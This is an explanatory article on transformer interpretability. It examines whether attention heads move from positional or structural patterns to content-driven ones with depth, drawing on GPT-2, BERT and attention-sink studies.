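# The shift from structural to content-driven attention across transformer layers, and how to test it

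## What it means for attention to follow position, structure or content

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it is now the standard basis for large language models. Within each layer, attention carries information from one token to another. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

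Researchers who study trained models often describe a change with depth, in which heads near the input attend according to the tokens' positions or the layout of the text, and heads in later layers attend according to what the tokens are. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a general introduction, describes a common version of this idea. Early layers attend locally or by position, middle layers develop syntactic and longer-range patterns, and late layers often spread their attention over many tokens, with some heads specific to the task. The description of late layers is a slightly different claim, since attention spread evenly over a text tracks neither position nor content in any useful sense. Testing the idea requires first defining what it means for attention to follow position, structure or content.

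### How one head works

Each token position has a hidden state at every layer. This is a vector that begins as a learned vector for the token and changes on the way up. A head multiplies the hidden state at position $i$ by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, and values are what it picks up there. For a pair of positions, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each of these vectors:

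$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This raw score is the attention logit. The division limits the score's size, because dot products tend to grow with $d$ and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the gradients too small for the network to learn from.

The softmax function then turns the logits of position $i$ into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

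Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights of each position always sum to one, even when no token is relevant. In that case much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that collects a large share of attention regardless of the text. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and another learned matrix maps the sum back to the size of the hidden state.

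Attention weights show where a head reads, but not how much each position contributes to the head's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that a large weight on a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the weighted sum of value vectors.

The original transformer had eight heads in each layer and six layers in each of its two stacks. GPT-2 small, an early language model that many later studies examine, has twelve layers of twelve heads. Every layer adds the output of its heads to the hidden states it received, then adds the output of a feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and passes the result to the next layer. A key therefore describes a token on its own only in the first layer. In later layers, the hidden state at a position also holds information that earlier heads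 have copied into it.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the induction mechanism, in which a head that matches content depends on an earlier head that follows position. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept. Then the cat". A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so writes a trace of "cat" into the hidden state of "slept". In a later layer, another head computes a query at the second "cat" that matches this trace, so it attends to "slept" and makes "slept" a more likely next word.

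### Why attention needs position information

The formulas above don't use word order. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) prove this in *Position Information in Transformers*. Reordering the input by a permutation matrix $P$ turns the matrix of scores $A$ into $PAP^\top$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, the output is the old output in the new order. Such a model treats "the cat chases the dog" as an unordered bag of words in which "the" appears twice. Designers therefore have to add information about order, which they can do in several ways.

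The oldest is an absolute position vector. The model adds a vector $p_i$ to the token vector $e_i$ before the first layer; the vector may come from fixed sine and cosine functions or from training. In the first layer the score between two positions, leaving out the scaling, then splits into four parts, with $M$ standing for the product of the query and key matrices:

$$(e_i + p_i)\,M\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i M e_j^\top + e_i M p_j^\top + p_i M e_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

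The first part depends only on the two tokens and the last only on the two positions. The middle two each combine a token with a position, as when a particular word attends more strongly to the start of a text. From the second layer on, the parts no longer separate as cleanly, because the hidden states already mix token and position information.

Other designs put relative distance into the score itself. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) describes the main variants: a learned vector for each distance, added to the key; a single learned number for each head and range of distances, as in Google's T5 model; or a penalty that grows linearly with distance, as in ALiBi. Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so that the rotations affect their dot product only through the distance between the two tokens.

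The causal mask is a less obvious source of positional information. A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens, so the mask sets their logits to minus infinity before the softmax. Position 2 can therefore attend to two tokens and position 10 to ten. If a head's logits are all equal, the first token gets a weight of 1/2 at position 2 and 1/10 at position 10, which is enough to tell the positions apart. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) generalizes this argument. Even if every logit depends only on distance, as RoPE is designed to ensure, the softmax denominator has more terms for later queries, so the weights depend on absolute position.

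Some models have no explicit position encoding, a design known as NoPE. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) conjectures that these models get information about token order from the causal mask. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a specific mechanism. Neighbouring positions average over nearly the same set of earlier tokens, so their hidden states resemble each other more than those of distant positions, and later layers could in principle use this resemblance to recover the order. BERT, which reads in both directions, has no causal mask and depends on its position vectors.

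### Four heads and one example

The following examples show how four imaginary heads attend to the text "The cat slept. Then the cat ate its food." Each word and each full stop counts as one token.

| Head | What it reads | A change that gives it away | What it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | From "ate", the second "cat" | Replace that "cat" with "dog": the head still reads one token back | Position |
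| Full-stop head | From "ate", the full stop after "slept" | Insert "black" before the second "cat": the full stop is now five tokens back instead of four, and the head still reads it | Structure |
| Duplicate-token head | From the second "cat", the first "cat" | Replace the first "cat" with "dog": the head has lost its target | Content |
| Pronoun head | From "its", the second "cat" | Replace that "cat" with "kitten": the link survives | Content, by way of meaning |

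Positional attention depends only on where tokens are, while content-driven attention depends on what they are and follows them when they move. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines both exactly, by holding the query fixed and shuffling the key vectors among the earlier positions. A head acts positionally on that input if the logit at each position stays the same, and symbolically (the paper's term for content-driven) if each logit moves with its key vector. A head can satisfy both conditions only when all those logits are equal, which makes its attention uniform.

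Most heads will fall somewhere between purely positional and purely content-driven. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) simplifies the logit to a content term plus a position term. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so under this simplification a head is purely positional if its content term is the same for every key, and purely content-driven if its position term is the same for every key. Real heads can also have the mixed terms from the four-part formula, which depend on both content and position. Empirical work therefore needs a cut-off. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, call a head positional if its largest weight falls on one particular relative position at least 90% of the time.

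The exact definitions have a limitation in deep layers: they rely on moving key vectors, which may themselves carry traces of position. Under Urrutia and colleagues' definition, a NoPE head is symbolic on every input because its logit formula contains no positional term. Yet with a causal mask, the hidden states feeding that head may still encode position. Swapping words in the text and recomputing every layer can therefore give a different result for the same head than swapping vectors at one layer.

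### Content without meaning, structure without fixed position

Some authors write "semantic" where others write "symbolic" or "content-driven". *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) defines semantic attention as tokens attending to each other by their meaning. But the tokens in its mathematical model are random vectors with no meaning in the ordinary sense, so semantic attention in the model is attention that depends on the tokens' vectors, which is a wider notion.

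A duplicate-token head can recognise a second "cat" without using the word's meaning. It only has to match identical tokens, so it would work equally well on nonsense. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) tests for such heads on sequences of random tokens that repeat after 100 places. A head's duplicate score is the average attention weight from each token in the second half to its earlier copy. Since the copy is always 100 places back, a head that always attends 100 places back would also score perfectly. Varying the length of the repeated stretch would distinguish the two kinds of head. Voita and colleagues describe heads that point to the rarest word in the sentence. Word frequency is a property of the token, and a head can track it without using the word's meaning.

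A link from "its" to "cat" seems a safer sign of meaning because a head cannot make it by matching identical tokens, but it could still reflect position. In the example, "cat" is two tokens before "its", so a head that always attends two tokens back would produce the same line on a diagram. The usual remedy is to compare heads with simple rules. For links between expressions that refer to the same thing, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) compares each head with a rule that picks the nearest other mention and a rule that picks the nearest one with the same main word. A head that does no better than the second rule may only be matching strings.

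Structural attention follows the form of the text: position, punctuation, delimiters, segment boundaries or grammatical role. Positional attention is therefore one kind of structural attention. A head that finds the last full stop has to respond to the token as well as its position, because a full stop can appear anywhere. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies structure on a larger scale, in prompts that combine a template, several retrieved documents and a question. A head that favours the first and last documents in such a prompt follows structure, even though the distance in tokens changes with the length of each document.

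Attention that follows grammar is harder to classify, because a head that links a verb to its object follows a formal relation, but which word is the object depends partly on the words in the sentence. Position is also easy to mistake for grammar. The determiner of an English noun is often the word just before it, so a previous-token head will appear to track determiners. Vig and Belinkov (2019) discuss this confusion for GPT-2 in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. To guard against it, Voita and colleagues call a head syntactic only if it finds the grammatical partner at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common relative position.

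Structural and content-driven attention overlap. A head that attends to full stops is structural by its target, but content-driven by the shuffling test, because its attention follows the full stop when the tokens are shuffled. A study that contrasts position with content will classify this head as content-driven, while one that contrasts structure with content will classify it as structural. If many early heads attend to punctuation, the two studies could report opposite trends across layers for the same model.

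### Three versions of the claim

Let $c(\ell)$ be the share of heads in layer $\ell$ that a given test classes as content-driven. The weakest version of the claim is that, across models, $c(\ell)$ is usually higher in deep layers than in shallow ones. A single model with a flat profile would not refute this, but a varied set of models in which depth and $c(\ell)$ show no association, or a negative one, would. It would also count heavily against the claim if reclassifying the punctuation heads made the rise disappear, because the trend would then depend on how those heads were labelled.

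A stronger version adds that the share never falls from one layer to the next. One real drop would refute this for the model tested. A small drop may only reflect where the cut-off was set, because in a layer with twelve heads, misclassifying one head changes the share by about eight percentage points. A drop is more convincing if it reappears on other texts and with a slightly different cut-off.

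In the strongest version of the claim, the model switches at a single depth from mainly positional layers to mainly content-driven ones. Yi and colleagues state a version of this as a formal proposition. They divide the variance of attention due to content by the variance due to position, and posit that this ratio is below one before some threshold layer $L^*$ and at least one from $L^*$ onward. The proposition would be false if the ratio never reached one, or if it reached one and later fell below it.

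A switch at $L^*$ requires the change in the ratio to be concentrated around that layer, with little change on either side. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because a ratio that rises slowly from below one to above one must cross one somewhere, even if nothing special happens at that layer. A long, even slope would be evidence against a switch, as would a substantial group of strongly positional heads in layers well above the supposed threshold.

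## GPT-2: how much each head's attention changes between texts

Vig and Belinkov made an early measurement of the claim in 2019, using GPT-2 small. They expected attention to vary between texts in heads that follow content, but to stay nearly the same in heads that follow position. To test this, they ran the model on thousands of sentences and measured how much each head's attention weights changed from one sentence to another.

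### Attention variability

Let $a_{ij}(x)$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in text $x$, and let $\bar a_{ij}$ be the average of this weight over all the texts. The attention variability of a head is

$$V = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} |a_{ij}(x) - \bar a_{ij}|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

The numerator adds up how far each weight lies from its average. The denominator, twice the total weight, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

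Suppose a token can attend to two positions, and a head gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in one text and 0.2 and 0.8 in another. Each position's average weight is 0.5, so each of the four weights differs from its average by 0.3, and the numerator is 1.2. The four weights sum to 2, so the denominator is 2 × 2 = 4 and the variability is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3. A head with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in both texts would have a variability of 0.

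The formula compares attention by position, regardless of which tokens are there. A previous-token head scores close to zero, because the previous token is always one step back. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all earlier tokens also scores zero, although it doesn't single out any position. A head that attends to the last full stop scores higher, because full stops fall in different places in different sentences. Much of what other studies call structural attention therefore has high variability, as does attention to content.

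The scores are easier to compare with each other than to interpret individually. If a head always puts all its attention on one of $n$ positions, each equally often, its variability is $1 - 1/n$. That is 0.5 for two positions and 0.9 for ten, so tokens near the start of a sentence, which have few positions to attend to, lower the score even for a head that depends entirely on content. Some later studies swap blocks of text within one prompt instead of comparing unrelated texts.

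### What changes with depth in GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov took their measurements on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not part of GPT-2's training data. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens, but the variability scores cover only the first ten tokens of each, so that every position had enough data. The positional patterns appeared to continue through the rest of the sentence. Encyclopedia sentences often open in similar ways, so a content-driven head could look steadier on them than on dialogue or song lyrics, which Vig and Belinkov suggest for further study.

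Many heads in the first layers had low variability. In layer 0, the first of 12, one head attends mostly to the current token and another spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens so far. These results support the first half of the claim for GPT-2 small. The paper shows a score for each of the 144 heads but sets no cut-off between positional and content-driven ones, so it doesn't give the share of content-driven heads in each layer, which is needed to test all three versions of the claim.

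The kinds of words that heads attend to also change with depth. The five heads that give the largest share of their attention to determiners, such as "the" and "a", are all in the first four layers, while the five that give the most to proper nouns are all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov suggest that heads need the wider context available in deep layers to identify named entities. But this contrast is only loosely related to position and content, because a head that attends to the previous token can look like one that attends to determiners.

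To see what individual heads respond to, Vig and Belinkov ranked 100,000 sentences by the largest single attention weight that each head produced. The top sentences for head 10 in layer 10 contain acronyms, and the head attends from the acronym to the phrase it stands for. A head that attended at a fixed distance would not find that phrase, so this is good evidence of content-driven attention. Head 2 in layer 11 attends from commas to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia". This head is harder to classify, because the place name ends right before the comma and a head that always attends to the previous token would produce the same pattern. The ranking also favours extreme cases, and most heads responded to several kinds of pattern.

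Two further measures describe how far a head reads and how widely it spreads its attention. Mean attention distance is the average of $i - j$ over all pairs of positions, weighted by attention. Attention entropy measures spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

It is zero when all the weight falls on one token and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally.

Attention distance was greatest in the deepest layers, but it didn't rise steadily. Layers 0 and 1 attended further back than layers 2 to 4, probably because many of their heads had high entropy and so attended to distant tokens as well as near ones. Distance and entropy had a correlation of 0.61 across all heads. Distance also varied widely between heads in the same layer (the standard deviation was 3.6 tokens), which an average over heads would hide.

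A head can have a long mean distance because it attends to specific content far back in the text or because it spreads its weight evenly. Head 1 in layer 5 had the longest mean distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, with an entropy of only 0.41. It attends to individual words in repeated phrases, wherever the earlier copy is. But a head that spreads its weight evenly also has a mean distance of about 13 tokens at the 28th token of a sentence, although its attention doesn't depend on content. The greater distances in deep layers therefore fit the claim but don't establish it.

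### The positional head with the best syntax score

Vig and Belinkov also asked which heads follow grammar. They used a parser, a program that marks dependency relations, which are grammatical links between pairs of words such as a verb and its object. The syntax alignment of a head is the share of its attention that runs between linked tokens:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)\, d_{ij}(x)}{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

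Here $d_{ij}(x)$ is 1 if the parser links the two tokens and 0 otherwise. Alignment was highest in layers 2 to 4, the third to fifth of twelve. The paper calls these the middle layers, though all three are in the first half of the model.

This result may not be evidence of a grammar stage between position and more specific content, because a head can have high syntax alignment without using grammar. Head 11 in layer 4 had the highest syntax alignment in the model, 0.42, but its variability was 0.004, the lowest of any head, so it was almost purely positional. It attends to the previous token, and in these sentences two neighbouring tokens have a 42% chance of being grammatically linked. Any head that always attends to the previous token will therefore score 0.42.

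The same problem affects less extreme heads. The chance of a link falls to 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart, so any head that attends to nearby tokens will have high alignment. Across all heads, alignment and distance correlated at −0.73, and the layers with the highest alignment also had the shortest distance. Much of the peak in layers 2 to 4 could come from distance alone.

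The paper's baseline doesn't settle this, because it is the share of all token pairs that have a link, regardless of distance. A fairer baseline would account for how far back each head attends. If a head gives half its attention to the previous token and half to the token five back, distance alone predicts an alignment of (0.42 + 0.07) / 2, or about 0.25. Only a higher score would suggest that the head responds to grammar. Head 11 in layer 4 scores no better than its distances predict. Voita and colleagues guard against the same error by requiring a syntactic head to beat a baseline that always picks the most common relative position.

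### A 24-layer model sorted by eye

Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, described a similar progression in a deeper model. They trained language models for speech recognition, plotted the attention weights of a 24-layer model with eight heads per layer, and sorted the layers by their appearance:

| Layers | Appearance of the attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short runs of two or three words |
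| 2–3 | A blur, roughly an average over all positions |
| 4–9 | A window of nearby words |
| 10–24 | Specific patterns, which the paper calls structured |

The order partly matches GPT-2, where attention is broad in the first two layers, then short-range, then longer-range. The 24-layer model also has very local attention in its first layer, before the broad attention, so the shift from position to content isn't steady.

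Irie and colleagues also trained the model without position encoding. It predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 59.2 on the test set instead of 60.8. The first layer now attended mainly to the current word, except that at some function words, such as "the" and "and", it attended to the marker at the start of the sentence. The other layers looked much the same as before, which suggests that explicit position vectors do not produce the sequence of blur, window and structured layers.

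This evidence is a weak test of the claim. The sorting had no numerical criterion, and the paper illustrates each category with a single example. Attention to nearby words may reflect their position or content that tends to be close by. "Structured" describes how a plot looks and doesn't establish whether the pattern would follow the words if they moved.

### Attention sinks

All of the GPT-2 scores exclude attention to the first token of the sentence. Vig and Belinkov found that this token receives 57% of the model's attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. They called this null attention, and later authors call the token an attention sink.

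A sink lets a head do almost nothing when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's value vector has a length close to zero. Attending to that token therefore adds little to the hidden state.

Keeping or dropping the sink can completely change how a study describes a layer. In an imaginary early layer, the 21st token of a text gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the ten tokens before it. In an imaginary later layer, the same token gives 0.8 to the first token, twenty steps back, and 0.02 to each of those ten.

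| | Mean distance, sink kept | Entropy, sink kept | Mean distance, sink dropped | Entropy, sink dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5.5 | 2.30 | 5.5 | 2.30 |
| Later layer | 17.1 | 0.96 | 5.5 | 2.30 |

The later layer appears to attend to distant tokens and focus sharply when the sink is included, but the two layers are identical after removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. Removing the sink is better for measuring which tokens supply information, though the score for a head that gives 97% of its attention to the first token is then based on only the remaining 3%.

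Variability is just as sensitive to whether the first token is included. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token in two texts, and gives two other tokens 0.08 and 0.02 in one text and 0.02 and 0.08 in the other. Its variability is 0.03 with the first token and 0.3 without it, so the same head could be classified as positional or content-driven.

Dropping the sink, the first token, can also create variability where the target never changes. For example, a previous-token head might give 0.8 to the previous token and 0.2 to the first in one text, and the reverse in another. Without the first token, the remaining weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the formula again gives 0.3. The head's target still depends on position, though content may affect how much weight that target gets. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one before computing variability would reduce the score to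 zero. Vig and Belinkov rescaled them for entropy but not for variability.

In GPT-2, the sink depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on which token it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, using 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11 of 12 (counting from 1), tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token an average of 56% of their attention. When the researchers replaced the first token's position vector with the second token's, this fell to under 2%. When they erased the first token's word vector but kept its position vector, it stayed at 56%.

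Dropping the first token affects the comparison between early and late layers because GPT-2's first three layers and its last layer have weaker sinks than the rest. This removes much more positional attention from the layers in between, so they will tend to look strongly positional when the sink is kept and more content-driven when it is dropped. If variability rises with depth, part of the rise may come from the choice to keep or drop the first token.

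### How sinks change with depth in newer models

Newer models also tend to have weak attention sinks in the first layers and strong ones in the middle layers. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found little attention on the first token in the initial layers, then a sudden jump around layer 2. The norm of the first token's hidden state also became much larger at that layer.

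Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same coincidence in several model families and tested whether the growth of the first token's hidden state causes heads to attend to that token. In Llama 3 8B, they prevented this growth by removing what the first feed-forward network adds to the token. The share of heads in the affected layers that gave the token an average attention weight of at least 0.3 fell from 85–100% to zero.

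They divide a model's layers into three stages. Attention is diffuse in roughly the first fifth of the layers, sinks dominate from there to about 85% of the depth, and attention becomes sharp and local in the remaining layers. There, many heads attend to the current token or the previous one, especially in models with RoPE. Bloom 1.7B, which doesn't use RoPE, returns to diffuse attention instead.

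A return to positional attention near the output would contradict the idea that a model switches to content once and stays there. The evidence for such a return is mainly example heads and plots of how much weight heads give to the first token and the current one, which don't show the share of positional heads in each layer. Attention to the current token is also ambiguous, because a head that matches similar content could pick out the token itself.

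*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes other models in which the first token's share of attention falls and then recovers with depth, instead of following a single rise and fall. Other tokens become sinks where the first token's share is lowest, and they remain sinks for 2 to 22 layers. In such a model, excluding only the first token would leave some sinks in the data.

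The layer where sinks form can also vary between prompts in the same model. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the first layer in which at least half the heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3, for eight recent models. In Qwen3-8B, this was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for the other 40. In GLM-Z1-32B, the layer varied widely. Llama 3.1-8B already had sinks at the first layer they measured.

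Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues concluded that the layer where the sink forms is fixed for each model. Prompt length may explain part of the disagreement, since the Qwen3 prompts had only 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, 499 of 500 prompts formed a sink at layer 7. In GLM-Z1-32B, however, the layer still varied with 256 tokens.

In some recent designs, the profile depends on the type of layer. GPT-OSS-20B alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers limited to a window of recent tokens. In a window layer, later tokens can't attend to the first one, so the sink disappears for a reason unrelated to what the heads have learned. Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the sink appears in some of those but not others. With 256 tokens, 11 of 50 prompts met Yang and Song's criterion at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51.

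Adding a gate to a head's output can also remove most of the sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output by learned values between 0 and 1, which lets the head contribute little without attending to the first token. The first token's average share of attention across layers fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 fell from 83% to 4%. The layer profiles of a gated and an ungated model could therefore differ greatly, mostly because of the sink.

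### Why low entropy does not mean content

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the attention weights, not on which tokens receive them, so low entropy, or focused attention, doesn't show that a head has found relevant content. If a token gives weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to three others, the entropy is about 0.39 in whatever order those weights fall. If a researcher then shuffles the three tokens, the entropy stays the same whether the head is positional and keeps its largest weight in the same place, or content-driven and moves that weight along with the token.

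A previous-token head, a duplicate-token head and a sink head can all have an entropy near zero. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues average entropy over all the tokens in a text, and they note that this measure can't separate sinks from heads that attend to the current or previous token. High entropy is also ambiguous, because a head may spread its weight evenly or divide it among many relevant words.

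*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports an entropy curve with three phases in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Entropy drops sharply in the shallow layers, gradually rises and then declines in the middle layers, and rises and falls again in the deep layers. The shape was similar across 11 tasks, from school mathematics to questions about long documents. The curve uses only the attention of the last token in each prompt, including its attention to the first token.

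The first drop is not evidence of a change from position to content. In Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues found that heads with consistently low entropy mostly behaved as sinks or attended to nearby tokens. The four heads with consistently high entropy were all in the first two layers. In the paper's examples, these four attended to words scattered across the prompt that were relevant to the answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that such heads combine meaning from the whole text. If so, some of the model's most content-driven heads are in its first two layers, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

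A masking experiment gives some evidence that these heads matter. Disabling all four cut the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 32 to 7, while disabling three low-entropy heads cut it only to 29. But three of the four were in the first layer, and neither of the comparison sets of four heads included any from that layer. The drop may therefore come from disrupting the first layer, on which all the others depend, rather than from losing high-entropy heads in particular. A large effect on the score also does not show whether a head follows position or content.

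Work on other designs suggests that sinks account for much of the dip in such curves. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) compares a standard transformer with several variants. In the standard model, entropy is high in the early layers, falls where sinks dominate and rises again near the end. In the models with gated attention, sinks are much weaker and the paper finds no clear dip in the middle layers.

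## BERT: removing the input's influence on attention

BERT is a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small. A typical input is a start marker and two passages of text, each followed by a separator. Vig and Belinkov measured how much attention varies between texts in GPT-2, but their scores don't show whether the model needs that variation. Researchers later tested this in BERT and similar models by replacing heads' attention with fixed patterns and measuring the loss.

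### Where each kind of head lies

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long, and recorded what every head attended to.

| Type of attention | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| More than half on the next token | Five heads, in layers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 |
| More than half on the previous token | Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 |
| Separators | Over half of all attention in layers 6–10 |
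| Best heads for particular grammatical relations | Layers 4 and 6–9 |
| Best head for linking mentions of the same thing | Layer 5 |

Six of the nine heads that attend to a neighbouring token are in the first four layers, and none are in the last four. This fits the weakest version of the claim, that content-driven attention is more common in deep layers. It fits a sharp switch less well, because layers 7 and 8 contain both previous-token heads and several of the best grammatical heads.

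To find the grammatical heads, Clark and colleagues measured how often each head attended most to a word's correct grammatical partner. They compared the results with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. A head in layer 8 found the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, against 40.0% for the rule. The best head for nouns that modify other nouns, in layer 4, scored 70.4%, but the rule scored 70.2%, so position alone could explain that result. The head in layer 5 found a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest mention with the same main word worked 52% of the time, so this head probably does more than match strings. Each of these heads was the best of 144 at one task, so we can't tell from their scores what share of each layer follows grammar or content.

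Deep heads also attend heavily to full stops and commas. Judged by attention weights alone, much of BERT's deep attention is therefore structural.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention maps by appearance into five types: attention to the special markers, attention to neighbouring tokens, a mixture of those two, attention within one sentence, and irregular patterns that change with the input. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. The irregular type made up between 32% and 61% of heads, depending on the task. They treat this share as an upper limit on the proportion of heads that could capture linguistic structure beyond neighbours and markers.

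These percentages come from models that were each fine-tuned on one task. On all tasks but one, fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers, where the claim predicts the most content-driven attention. A fine-tuned BERT's layer profile may therefore differ from the original model's in those layers.

### Large weights on short vectors

The amount of attention on separators overstates their influence, because a head's output also depends on the vectors it reads. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

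$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They measure token $j$'s contribution by the length of its term in the sum, $a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$.

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a separator and 0.1 to the word "cat". If the separator's transformed vector has length 0.5 and the word's has length 9, their contributions are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The word therefore contributes twice as much as the separator, even though its attention weight is a ninth as large.

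BERT behaves similarly. On 992 extracts from the data Clark and colleagues used, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on a separator and the length of its transformed vector. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. The separators contributed little despite receiving a large share of the attention weight.

The attention weights in layers 6 to 10 mostly follow the layout of the input, but when measured by contribution, the heads in these layers often take in almost no information. The separators seem to act as attention sinks. In the direct-object head in layer 8, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to separators. Clark and colleagues also found that, from layer 5 onward, small changes in attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's word predictions.

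Correcting for vector length doesn't necessarily make the remaining attention content-driven. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) applied the correction to heads that tended to survive pruning. Attention to the special markers shrank, and more of these heads appeared to follow the previous or next token, a positional pattern that attention to the separators had partly hidden.

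The correction is also biased towards rare words, which have longer transformed vectors in BERT (the rank correlation between frequency rank and length is 0.75). A head that attended equally to every word in a sentence would therefore seem to favour the rare ones. Lengths also omit direction, so two large contributions may cancel each other. Each vector already mixes information from several tokens, and when *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) traced contributions back to the original input, heads that attended to markers or neighbours looked much like the irregular ones.

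### Replacing attention with its average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested BERT's need for input-dependent attention directly. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over a set of $N$ texts:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x a_{ij}(x)$$

They then made the head use $C$ for every input. The frozen head still copies information from the words, because its value vectors depend on them, but the words no longer affect where it attends. A previous-token head works as before, because its average is the same as its usual attention. But if a head attends to position 2 in half the texts and position 5 in the other half, its average puts a weight of 0.5 on each, so it can no longer attend to only the right one.

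The experiment contrasts content with a combination of position and layout, rather than with position alone. To make averaging sensible, Hassid and colleagues moved the last separator to the end of the input and, when there were two sentences, put the other separator exactly in the middle. Attention to a separator therefore always falls on the same position, and the average preserves it.

The study tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in a 12-layer and a 24-layer version. It left the weights of each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on the model's hidden states for six English tasks. Fixing every attention matrix, so that it no longer depended on the input, lowered the scores by 8% on average.

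The table gives the scores for the 12-layer RoBERTa. "Distance only" gives every head the same fixed pattern, in which attention falls with distance, and "removed" sets all attention to zero. The last column is the share of attention's benefit that remains when the averages are used: (averaged − removed) / (normal − removed).

| Task | Normal | Averaged | Distance only | Removed | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
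| Part of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |

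The small average loss makes content-driven attention look less important than it is. On paraphrases, a model with no attention scores only 0.05 below the normal one, so fixing the attention has little room to lower the score. Compared with having no attention, fixed attention provides nearly all the benefit of normal attention for labeling parts of speech and names, but only about a quarter of it for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These fractions are rough, especially for paraphrases, because the published scores have two decimals.

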